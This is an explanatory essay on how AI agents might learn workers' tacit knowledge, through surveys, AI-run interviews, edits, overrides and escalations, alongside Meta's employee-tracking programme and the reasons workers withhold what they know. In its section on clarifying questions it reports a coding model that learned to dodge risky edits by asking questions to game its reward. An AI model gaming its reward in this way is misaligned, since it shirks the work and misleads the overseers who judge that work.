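Interviewing 200 clerks about their difficult calls would take months, and surveys reach far more people. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) presents WORKBank, a Stanford University database. Between January and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on computers. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks they knew. Fifty-two AI experts also judged what AI agents could do at the time, but those judgements are now well out of date.

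Workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks, even though workers had first considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job. The most common reason for wanting this was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint.

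Workers also rated how much human involvement they wanted, from H1, where the AI handles the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2%. (Stanford University's *What workers really want from AI* incorrectly reports this as 45.2% of respondents.) Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. On 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

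Shao and colleagues call these the levels workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who doubts that AI can do the task and one who would hate to give the task up might both answer H4. Their employer would need to respond differently to each, since a better system might satisfy the first worker but not the second.

WORKBank records what workers want to automate, not how they define the task. It took its task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A credit analyst could rate the task of analysing financial statements to judge the risk of a loan, but could not use the rating scales to say that a bankruptcy caused by medical bills should count for less. Some workers may have made such points in the recorded interviews, which Shao and colleagues suggest searching for tasks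 that O*NET lacks.

If the utility ran the same survey, it might learn that the clerks would happily give up balance enquiries but want to keep payment plans. That would help it divide the work, but it would not learn that the manager thinks of a plan as six instalments, while the clerks think of it as an amount the customer can keep paying.

### Interviews run by language models

A language model can ask thousands of people follow-up questions at once, which might combine the depth of an interview with the reach of a survey. Anthropic (2025) used a language model to interview 1,250 professionals about working with AI, and its *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on similar conversations in 159 countries and 70 languages.

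People are no more reliable when they describe their work to a machine than when they describe it to a person. According to Aigazine, the professionals said that 65% of their AI use was augmentation (working with the AI) and 35% was automation (handing the task over). In chat logs, the shares were 47% and 49%. The logs may cover different people and tasks, but the difference is large enough that a designer should check the logs as well as ask people.

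To test how much a chatbot could find out, Korn and colleagues had one built on GPT-4o interview students playing the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort who wanted new software. Over 33 interviews, the better of two versions fully recovered 60.9% of the requirements and partly recovered another 12.8%. That version had a three-sentence prompt, while the other had detailed interviewing guidelines. But the students had just read about the business in a written scenario, so they didn't have to put years of habit into words. The chatbot also ended interviews too quickly when people seemed short of time, sometimes without asking who else it should talk to, a question that at a utility might lead it from the manager to the clerks.

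Knowledge is often scattered across many people. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that questions one employee after another, following their suggestions about whom to ask next, until it can describe a company data table. They ran it 864 times in invented companies of 20 to 200 people. In each company, one employee initially knew everything about the table, and parts of that knowledge had spread to colleagues. In the largest companies, the agent reached that employee in only 14% of runs, but it could often piece the description together from what the others knew.

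GPT-4o mini simulated all the employees from written notes on what each one knew, so none of them had knowledge they couldn't put into words. The main result, "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of runs, is weaker than it sounds because it means only that the final description mentioned every column of the table, and the agent had the column names from the start. Zuin and colleagues say they are now trying the agent with real employees at Kunumi, their employer, and that early results show better documentation, but they give no figures.

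Results from interviews with real people appeared in 2026, though they mostly concern how participants felt about the interviews. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, analysed 66 spoken interviews that an AI conducted with software professionals and students in Brazil, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. About 91% of the participants felt comfortable, but 29% complained of generic questions and 27% of too little depth. These figures exclude people who gave up partway. The researchers received only the AI's summaries, so they could not check what the summaries had left out.

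A larger study, *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026), interviewed 246 people with work experience about using language models in their jobs. After each answer, a small model estimated the person's expertise and adjusted the next question to match. Its final estimate agreed with people's own ratings in 78.9% of cases, and those it judged more expert got harder questions. The model ran on the researchers' own equipment, which would suit a utility that doesn't want to send clerks' remarks about customers to an outside company. The study measured whether the questions suited the person but didn't measure whether the answers contained anything a manager didn't know.

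The topics an AI interviewer covers may matter more than how well it adapts. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a model interviewed 46 adults for an hour each about their lives and characters. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict the answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person, while guessing the most common answer would have scored 40.7%. A second model found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice for 85% of the errors it examined. The transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types.

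Su and colleagues used everyday dilemmas, not work tasks, and did not test interviews about particular decisions. Still, their result is a good reason not to expect that asking a clerk what kind of person she is, or what she values in customer service, will show whom she would give a second plan. An interviewing model could instead ask each of the 200 clerks for one difficult call, play back the recording and work through Klein's probes. The utility could then compare the answers with a separately compiled list of steps and decisions, as the researchers did with the surgeons. None of these studies of AI interviewers has tried that with people describing their own jobs.

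## What a deployed agent can learn from the people it works with

Once the billing agent is running, the utility can learn from the clerks without interviewing them. The phone system records how they handle the calls the agent passes on. If the agent also drafts emails for clerks to check, the software can store every edit they make and log each of the agent's decisions they reverse. The agent can also ask a clerk a question in the middle of a case. The utility might then retrain the model on these records, put some of them in the prompt as examples, or have someone rewrite the instructions. The records take little extra effort to collect because they come from work people were already doing, and they include cases nobody thought of before launch. But they mostly show what people did, so someone still has to work out why they did it.

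### Tutors and their pupils' mistakes

Cho and colleagues tested whether a language model can turn records of skilled work into advice for beginners. They used 700 conversations in which novice tutors taught mathematics to children in grades one to five. Each ends with a child's mistake and the novice's reply. The researchers who collected the conversations had asked expert teachers how they would have replied. They had also interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their reasoning in three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

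Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced a guide with eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, it also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another that used the conversations but was limited to three steps.

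The researchers then recruited five groups of 100 people online, none of whom had experience tutoring mathematics, and excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Four of the groups received a guide. Everyone saw three worked examples and replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The last column shows how far the novices' average score fell below that of experts who replied to the same mistakes.

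| Guidance | Participants | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, from conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

The group with the eight-step guide did significantly better than each of the others. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Its replies using the guides drawn freely from conversations again scored higher than those using the interview guide, by 0.25 points, and higher than the experts' own replies, by 0.68.

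Cho and colleagues think this supports Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. The guide's length can't explain the result, since the one written without conversations had nine steps. But the clear advantage over the interview guide was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either test. The experts had also put the caring part into words, since their framework included "Encourage the student" as one of about ten possible strategies. GPT-4o instead made acknowledging the child's effort a separate step, and about 60% of the replies from novices with that guide began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from a college's web page for tutors worked about as well overall, though they produced less useful replies. The model may therefore have partly rediscovered ordinary good advice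 and put it where beginners would notice it.

GPT-4o was also grading replies based on its own guides, so eight experienced tutors scored 40 replies as a check, without knowing which guide was behind each one. Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The results were similar when a model from another company graded the replies. When Cho and colleagues repeated the reply-writing test with two newer Claude models, guides from conversations still beat the interview guide, but they no longer clearly beat guides the models had written without conversations. Newer models' training may already cover how good tutors talk. It is much less likely to cover what happens after two estimated bills at one particular utility, so records of work should matter more there.

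Nobody in the tutoring study disputed that the goal was for the child to understand, but Cho and colleagues still had to add a sentence to the definition of usefulness so that a reply that gave away the answer would score badly. The data also showed which reply came from an expert. At the billing desk, the manager and the clerks disagree about both what makes a good call and who the experts are. The manager might choose the clerks with the shortest calls, and the model would learn to send a payment link early, while the clerks might choose colleagues whose customers seldom call back, and the model would learn to check the previous two bills. Each guide would score well with a grader that used the same definition of a good call, so repeating the experiment at the utility would not show which guide to use.

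Records of behaviour can still be more accurate than what people say about themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices about when they would want an AI system to offer a draft. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but the effort of writing the text predicted their choices and urgency did not. A system based on their stated preferences predicted 57.7% of choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. Neither system was very accurate, and the choices concerned invented situations. A system that learned from the clerks' behaviour would also copy their habit of cutting people short on busy afternoons.

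### What an edit means

Suppose the agent drafts an email asking a customer for £80 a month, and a clerk changes this to £10 every Saturday. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on such a change. The model can imitate the edited email as a correct answer. It can learn only that the edited email is better than the draft, which is safer if the clerk fixed one fault and left others. Or the developers can measure how much text the clerk changed and train the model to write drafts that need fewer changes. The best method depends on the users and the data, so the paper combines all three.

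The amount of text changed can be a misleading measure of an edit's importance. Replacing "£80 a month" with "£10 every Saturday" changes only a few words but may keep the customer's debt from going to collectors, while adding a friendly opening could give the model a penalty ten times as large.

Their proofs also rely on an assumption about users. For any two replies A and B to the same request, it says that

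(chance of changing A into B) ÷ (chance of changing B into A) = (ideal probability of B) ÷ (ideal probability of A)

where the ideal probabilities describe how often the best possible system would give each reply. This is reasonable for one person with stable tastes. But suppose the utility pools everyone's edits, and the manager changes £10 a week into £80 a month as often as the clerks do the reverse. The ratio is then 1, and the model learns that the two plans are equally good, though nobody at the utility thinks so.

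Developers can also discard the edits that matter. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people organise events by email, has separate instructions for learning from edits to plans and edits to emails. The email instructions tell the model to learn only from changes in format and style, and to ignore changes in content, such as dates. A model following them would learn that a clerk prefers "Thanks" to "Best regards", but not that she moved the payment to Saturday.

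Most evidence that agents can learn from edits comes from simulated users. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), an early study, had GPT-4 do the editing, and Misra and colleagues also used simulated users. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) ran similar experiments with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. The system wrote summaries for a particular audience, such as children watching television, and tried to learn from the user's edits. With simulated users, after a single edit, the two learning methods tested both beat a system that did not learn.

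With 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement. The other did, but its eight participants seemed tired and mostly just cut sentences, so Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped. The study was small, and its methods were simpler than the best available. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers had excluded 18 for finishing too quickly and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, though they note that an unchanged summary may mean either that the summary was good or that the person made little effort. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that people asked to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion made far fewer and smaller edits than expected. If clerks approve drafts without reading them when the queue is long, an agent that learns from edits will treat those drafts as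 its best work.

### Forty support staff at Airbnb

Airbnb's customer support is the real workplace most like the billing desk. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 support staff label a language model's suggestions while answering customers' messages. The system offered two replies, and staff marked which they preferred, whether they would use it and why, which company documents were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Each person labelled about 11 cases a day, for a total of over 5,000.

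With these labels, the company could update its models in weeks instead of three months. The share of relevant documents that the system found rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, and staff adopted its replies 4.5% more often. Staff could also report unwritten practices, which is how a clerk's rule about estimated bills might reach an agent. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the reports of missing knowledge that staff made during the case, compared with 63.9% of those made after the conversation.

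Staff sometimes marked one thing and did another. They might mark the first reply as better but send the second, or reject a reply for its formatting and then use the same formatting. Zhao and colleagues classify these mismatches as labelling errors. A filter for these and other faults removed 34.5% of the examples before the company trained the model that writes replies. Many of the mismatches must have been slips. But a person may also prefer one reply and send another because a policy or a target requires it, and at a billing desk that would be a sign of a priority gap.

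The difference between liking a reply and using it also affected the trained model. Training on the replies staff clearly preferred raised the model's helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but made its citations of company documents less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, citations became more accurate than at the start, but helpfulness rose only to 0.718.

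The helpfulness score combined a prediction of what the company's experts would prefer with criteria the company had set. The pilot was short, and Zhao and colleagues left customer satisfaction and resolution time for later work. They therefore showed that staff can teach a system to write replies that staff and the company like, but they did not show whether customers had to write again.

### Overrides in warehouses

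An override log usually contains the system's recommendation and what the person did instead, but not the reason. If a clerk replaces the agent's £80 plan with £10 a week, she may know that the customer can't afford £80. She may think keeping people away from the collectors matters more than faster repayment. Or she may be protecting herself, if failed plans count against her record.

In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software specified which box to use and the sequence for filling it. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they found a better solution using information the software lacked, and sometimes they were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

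Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions in advance. In a randomised experiment, it cut such switches from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages it targeted and reduced the packing time for those packages by 4.5%. The original software was designed to fill boxes as tightly as possible and took little account of how people pack. The new algorithm didn't need to determine whether the packers were right, because a packer who struggles with a tight box will be slow either way. But an agent trained this way at the billing desk would propose whatever plan the clerks tend to accept, even when they are wrong.

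Amazon has been testing software that assigns staff to different parts of a warehouse, and Business Insider reported in July 2026 that some warehouse managers kept overriding it. Here the managers are the practitioners and the company is the commissioner. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers complained that the software moved people away from urgent work and ignored individual strengths. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a fuller account from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that some managers wanted extra staff to maintain their own area's output, and that at some sites people altered time records to hide hours. A log of the overrides would look much the same whether a manager knew about an urgent delivery or wanted to protect his own figures.

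In internal documents quoted in both accounts, the company treats the overrides mainly as an obstacle. In one, it wrote that it couldn't properly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing the recommendations. A spokesperson said the report's central premise was incorrect because the software was on trial in a few warehouses, managers still made the final decisions, and the company was adjusting the system in response to feedback.

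Amazon is right that if managers always add two people, nobody learns what would have happened without the extra people. But if the company enforces every recommendation, it no longer learns what the managers would have corrected. One way to learn both is to block overrides in some cases, preferably chosen at random, and compare the results. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested what happened when Zalando, an online fashion retailer, blocked staff from changing the prices its algorithms had set. Their first experiment suggested that staff changes can worsen commercial results, especially for products where the algorithms should do well. A utility should be more careful than a retailer about running such an experiment on people in debt.

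The circumstances of an override also help to interpret it. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer, where managers improved on a model's forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when other people pressured them or they had the wrong incentives. A useful log of overrides would therefore include what information the system had and whose targets the decision affected.

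### Calls the agent passes on

When the agent escalates a case by handing it to a clerk, the utility can record the conversation, the agent's reason for stopping and what the clerk did next. Each record shows how an experienced person handled a difficult case. The team can use these records as examples, or to write a rule that lets the agent handle similar cases itself.

The records include only cases that the agent recognised as difficult. They would leave out Monday's call from the woman with the doubled bill, because the agent thought it had dealt with her question. The agent will also learn to keep calls it should escalate if the manager counts every transfer as a failure and the team trains it on that figure. The utility could have clerks review a random 2% of the calls the agent closed by itself, and check which of those customers rang back.

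A clerk who receives a call with a recommendation attached may accept it without question. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) analyses a system that learns what users know by observing when they depart from its recommendations. As the recommendations get better, users tend to follow them blindly, and the system stops learning. In the model, it learns much faster if it makes no recommendation when the options seem about equally good. The billing agent could likewise give the clerk the facts of a close case without suggesting a plan, so that she has to use her own judgement.

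### Asking during the work

The agent can also ask people what they want, though models have been poor at this without special training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted to ask, but not trained to, either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model by rewarding it for asking when a request was ambiguous, and for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more likely.

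Other training methods have produced better questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a trained model asked simulated users about software tasks before work began. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Asking fewer questions matters in an office because busy clerks will soon stop answering an agent that interrupts them unnecessarily.

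These tests generally assume one correct answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives each task a single intended specification and leaves parts of it out. *LHAW* (2026) takes its answers from the original, complete request. An agent that asks whether a customer may take 18 months to pay would get a different answer from the manager than from a clerk. If it asks only one of them, it will finish the task without discovering that they disagree. A ranking of instructions determines which answer the agent follows, but doesn't require it to ask the other person.

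Training an agent to ask can also go wrong. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. But part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's code edits, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The company noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A billing agent with a similar reward might ask clerks about every difficult account, and anyone who looked only at the number of questions would think it was being careful.

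### Which gaps the signals can reveal

None of these studies compared the signals by the kind of disagreement they reveal, so the entries in this table are inferences.

| Signal | Knowledge gap | Priority gap | Conflict of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | Good, if people agree who the experts are | Poor, because past targets shaped the behaviour | Poor |
| Edits | Good for facts and wording | Some, if the team keeps each group's edits separate | Poor |
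| Overrides | Good, if someone checks the outcomes | Some, if people who know the outcomes keep overriding | Some, if overrides follow bonuses or personal targets |
| Escalations | Good, but only for cases the agent finds difficult | Some, if clerks' decisions regularly depart from the manager's rule | Some, if one group gets all the difficult work |
| Answers to questions | Good, if the agent asks someone who knows | Good, if it asks both sides | Poor, unless people admit what they stand to gain |

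All five can help with missing knowledge. For the other gaps, the utility needs to know who made each choice and why, and it loses that information if it pools everyone's data before training.

### A record that preserves disagreement

One remedy would be to keep a short written record when people's edits, overrides or answers conflict. The form below is an untested proposal. Its first four fields resemble the questions of the critical decision method, and the other four keep the viewpoints separate, as some requirements engineers do.

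In the example, a woman asks for a second payment plan but can afford only £5 a week, which is too little to meet the 12-month limit. The agent passes her call to a clerk, who agrees to a plan of about 18 months, and the manager objects when she sees it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | The customer owes £390, and an earlier plan failed. Her plan would take 78 weeks, and the limit for the agent is 12 months. |
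| Cue | She added up her rent and bus fares aloud before she named £5. |
| Action | The clerk set up a payment of £5 every Friday. |
| Reason | If a second plan fails, the account goes to debt collectors. A small payment is easier to keep up. |
| Who holds the view | The clerk who took the call, and five of the seven colleagues who heard the recording. |
| Who disputes it | The manager, who says long plans usually fail and the utility has to borrow in the meantime. Two clerks also expect long plans to fail. |
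| Who decides | The director of customer services, because the manager's bonus depends on debts collected this year. Until then, the agent keeps passing such calls to clerks. |
| Review | 1 March, with figures on how many plans of over 12 months customers are still paying. |

A log entry reading "plan changed by clerk" would not show what the dispute is about. With the form, the utility knows to check before the review whether long plans usually fail, and the answer may change some minds. If the manager still objects because of the cost of borrowing, the manager and the clerk have different priorities, and the director has to settle the difference.

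The team could turn the director's decision into an instruction for the agent and keep the record with it. Anyone who later wants to change the 12-month limit could then see who opposed it and what evidence they were waiting for. A language model could draft the first four fields from the recording for the clerk to correct, but it should not add a reason she didn't give.

Filling in the form for every call would take too long, so the utility would have to keep it for repeated or costly disagreements. The manager could also use the form to make her decisions look consultative while always choosing someone friendly to her view to decide. And clerks might leave the field for who holds a view blank, because a clerk needs to feel fairly secure in her job to put her name beside an opinion her manager disputes.

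## Why workers may withhold what they know

A clerk may leave that field blank to protect more than her manager's goodwill. If only she and a few colleagues can tell which payment plans will fail, the utility needs them, but it may need them less once an agent can do the same. Her knowledge may also earn her a better rating, or leave her free to treat customers as she thinks right, since nobody above her knows enough to object. *Strategic silence* means deliberately withholding such knowledge. A more skilful interviewer will not help much, because she could already put what she knows into words and is choosing not to.

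The worker's silence can make a conflict of interests look like a knowledge gap. The manager doesn't know that estimated bills come back, and would change her target if she did. Asking what the manager would want if she were fully informed would therefore suggest a knowledge gap, but it wouldn't explain why nobody has told her.

Workarounds are even riskier to disclose. Suppose the clerks record meter readings under the code for a faulty meter because the software has no code for repeated estimates. If they tell an interviewer how they cope, they admit to making false records. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss.

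Still, much knowledge goes unshared simply because nobody asks for it. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran an experiment in an American sales call centre. Agents whom the researchers encouraged to seek a partner's advice in structured meetings sold over 20% more, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Paying partners for their joint results, which was meant to make people more willing to share, raised sales only temporarily. But these agents were helping a colleague, and they had no reason to think that the colleague would take over all their calls.

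### The ratchet effect

Workers paid by results have long had a reason to hide how much they can do. Under the *ratchet effect*, good performance raises future targets, so workers who expect this hold back.

Suppose a billing clerk must settle 30 accounts a day and earns £2 for each one above that. She finds a method that lets her settle 40. The manager reviews targets every quarter, which has 60 working days, and raises the target only to match anyone who beats it by more than 10%.

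| What the clerk does | Bonus in the first quarter | Bonus in each later quarter | Bonus over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles 40 a day | £1,200 | £0 | £1,200 |
| Settles 33 a day | £360 | £360 | £1,440 |
| Settles 40 a day under a target fixed for the year | £1,200 | £1,200 | £4,800 |

The clerk does better by hiding the method, and the utility loses seven settled accounts a day as a result. If the target stayed fixed, both the clerk and the utility could gain, provided that an extra settled account is worth more than £2 to the utility. But once the manager has seen the clerk settle 40 accounts a day, the manager will be tempted to raise the target, and a clerk who foresees this will stop at 33 whatever the manager promises.

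The sociologist Donald Roy described this behaviour in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). He spent eleven months in 1944 and 1945 as a drill operator in an American factory that paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. On easy jobs, the machinists could have earned far more than $1.25 an hour, but they stopped at that amount because they expected the company to retime the job and cut the piece rate if anyone turned in more. Some reached the limit by the middle of a shift and idled through the rest. On jobs where they could not earn much above the minimum, they worked slowly and took the 85 cents. About thirty years later, the sociologist Michael Burawoy happened to work in the same plant, where operators still kept to an agreed ceiling.

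Workers hold back less when they can go elsewhere. In the laboratory experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), workers restricted output substantially when there was no competition, but hardly at all when either firms or workers had to compete for each other. A clerk at the only utility in the region is closer to the case without competition. She also risks more than Roy's machinists, who still ran the drills after the company cut a piece rate, because an AI agent that has learned her method can use it without her.

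### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

An employer can try to avoid the problem by recording the work instead of asking about it. On 21 April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing software to do this on its US employees' computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software, called the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. The stated purpose was to train AI models on things they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A memo said employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

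In a separate memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents do most of the work while people direct and review them. He wanted agents to detect where people had felt the need to intervene. A spokesperson said Meta would use the MCI data only to train models and never to assess performance. But Reuters also reported that the company was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, starting on 20 May.

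When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could do so on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. But heise online's *After protests* reports that some staff repeatedly ignored the consent prompt and others disabled the program in their device settings. On 12 May, flyers appeared in several American offices calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and directing people to a petition. TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that the flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, the American law on workers' right to organise. Press reports put the number of signatures at more than 1,500 in early June and more than 1,800 in September.

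#### Conflicting accounts

Meta and its employees disagreed about what its MCI software collected. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, said the software covered more than 200 apps and websites. A Meta spokesperson said the focus was on how people interact with computers, not what was on their screens. But in its answers to staff, Meta acknowledged that MCI would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to American employees, including those from colleagues abroad.

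One employee analysed the program's log files and concluded that it also collected code changes, web addresses and whatever people copied and pasted, and stored it all unencrypted. She thought the data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job." Colleagues replicated her analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the details, and her post later disappeared. Meta's denial would be more convincing if the company had said which findings were wrong.

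In early June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption, though it did not explain who would qualify. TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* quotes a memo that attributed the change to concerns about personal data, battery life and control. TNW's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports a different account from Bosworth. He said the recordings contained too much of the same thing, so the company had added wider opt-outs a couple of weeks after the launch, including an "infinite pause". But the memo came about six weeks after the launch and set a 30-minute limit. By "infinite pause" he may have meant that employees could pause again each time the 30 minutes ran out.

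#### Exposure and suspension

On Monday 22 June an internal security notice warned that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone at Meta. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that the tables included private conversations and performance data. One employee also reported seeing tax and medical records (Quartz, 2026). Meta rated the exposure 2 on a scale from 0, the most severe, to 5, and paused the tracking program. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth told staff that the program had not met the standards set in its privacy review.

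He later said that only a handful of people could access the data, but that a researcher had put a transformed copy of some of it where it did not belong. This is consistent with the security notice if access to the original recordings stayed restricted and only the copy was left unsecured.

In mid-September MCI was still suspended. Meta had not permanently cancelled it and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company had not explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any models on them.

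Employees objected partly because they feared being replaced. They also worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, a concern that people with secure jobs might have shared. The two concerns need different responses, since encryption doesn't address an employee's fear that the agent will take her job.

### Actions without reasons

If the utility had kept the same kind of record of the clerk who set up the £10 payment plan, the log would show her opening the customer's account, starting to enter £80, deleting it and typing £10. The £80 would appear only because she had begun to type it. The log would not include the customer's hasty "fine", the woman he reminded her of, or the lunches where the clerks had worked out how to treat people like him.

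Recordings can still be useful. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggestions from a system trained on past conversations with customers. Those with the system resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The system had apparently learned some of what the best agents did without anyone explaining it. But it was trained on whole conversations, in which agents tell customers a good deal about their reasons, and clicks and keystrokes contain much less of that information.

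Bosworth said that a model needs variety, because many copies of one action amount to a single example. Recordings of a thousand clerks choosing from the same menu may therefore add less than a recording of one difficult payment plan, and clerks have the most reason to keep the difficult plans to themselves.

People also work differently when someone is watching. In *Money and Motivation* (1955), William Foote Whyte records a machinist telling a newcomer that, while the company timed a job, he should add movements he would never make when really running it. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein reports that workers in a Chinese mobile phone factory had found faster ways to assemble phones but used the official method when managers were near, so a camera on the open lines would have recorded the slower method. When he had curtains hung around a few of the production lines,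 their output rose by 10% to 15%.

No public evidence shows how MCI changed the way Meta's employees worked. But a pause button could make the problem worse, since people will press it before doing something they don't want on record. If billing clerks paused the software whenever they used the faulty-meter code, the recordings used to train an agent would include no cases where the code was needed.

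### Who owns what a clerk has learned

The employer can argue that the clerk has no right to withhold this knowledge. The utility paid for her training and for every hour she spent watching payment plans fail, and it lost the money when they did. It owns the call recordings. Older colleagues taught her much of the rest, also in paid time. If she could charge for each useful habit, the utility would be paying for it twice. And while she keeps quiet about estimated bills, customers keep getting incorrect bills.

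She could reply that her wage pays for her work, and that she agreed to it when nobody expected the work to train a replacement. The law partly supports her. Courts in many countries protect an employer's trade secrets but let employees take their general skill and experience to the next job. The English Court of Appeal drew this distinction in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a dispute over a sales manager who had set up a rival business. The utility could therefore forbid her to take its customer list, but it could hardly stop her from using her skill at telling when someone won't keep a promise.

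The employer has a better claim than she does to facts such as what happens after two estimated bills. She learned them at work, withholding them harms customers, and any decent handover would include them. Its claim to all the savings is weaker when it uses her judgement to replace her. But who owns the knowledge makes little practical difference, because no court could make her mention the early "fine" when nobody else knows she noticed it. The employer needs her cooperation, so it has to offer her terms.

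### Terms for sharing knowledge

Some experimental evidence supports paying workers for their contributions. In *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas* (2017), Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth studied 19 teams at a large technology company. Employees in randomly chosen teams received rewards if the company approved their ideas. The rewards substantially improved the quality of the ideas and led more employees to contribute. However, the scheme covered improvements to products and processes, and a clerk might want much more for knowledge that could end her job.

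Workers' knowledge is also hard to price. As the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and then he no longer needs to pay. Nobody offers workers a price for knowledge captured in recordings. The most skilled support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study gained little speed from a system that had learned from conversations like theirs, and the quality of their work fell slightly. WIRED reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended MCI by telling staff that they were on average much more intelligent than the contractors Meta could hire to produce such data. But contractors are paid specifically to produce it, so if employees' data is better, that is an argument for paying them for it too.

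An employer can instead limit what it will do with the knowledge. A utility might promise not to discipline anyone for a workaround disclosed in an interview. Meta promised to keep its recordings out of performance reviews, but it had said they were for training agents, so the promise did not address workers' fear of being replaced. The June exposure also showed that a company can break a promise about data unintentionally.

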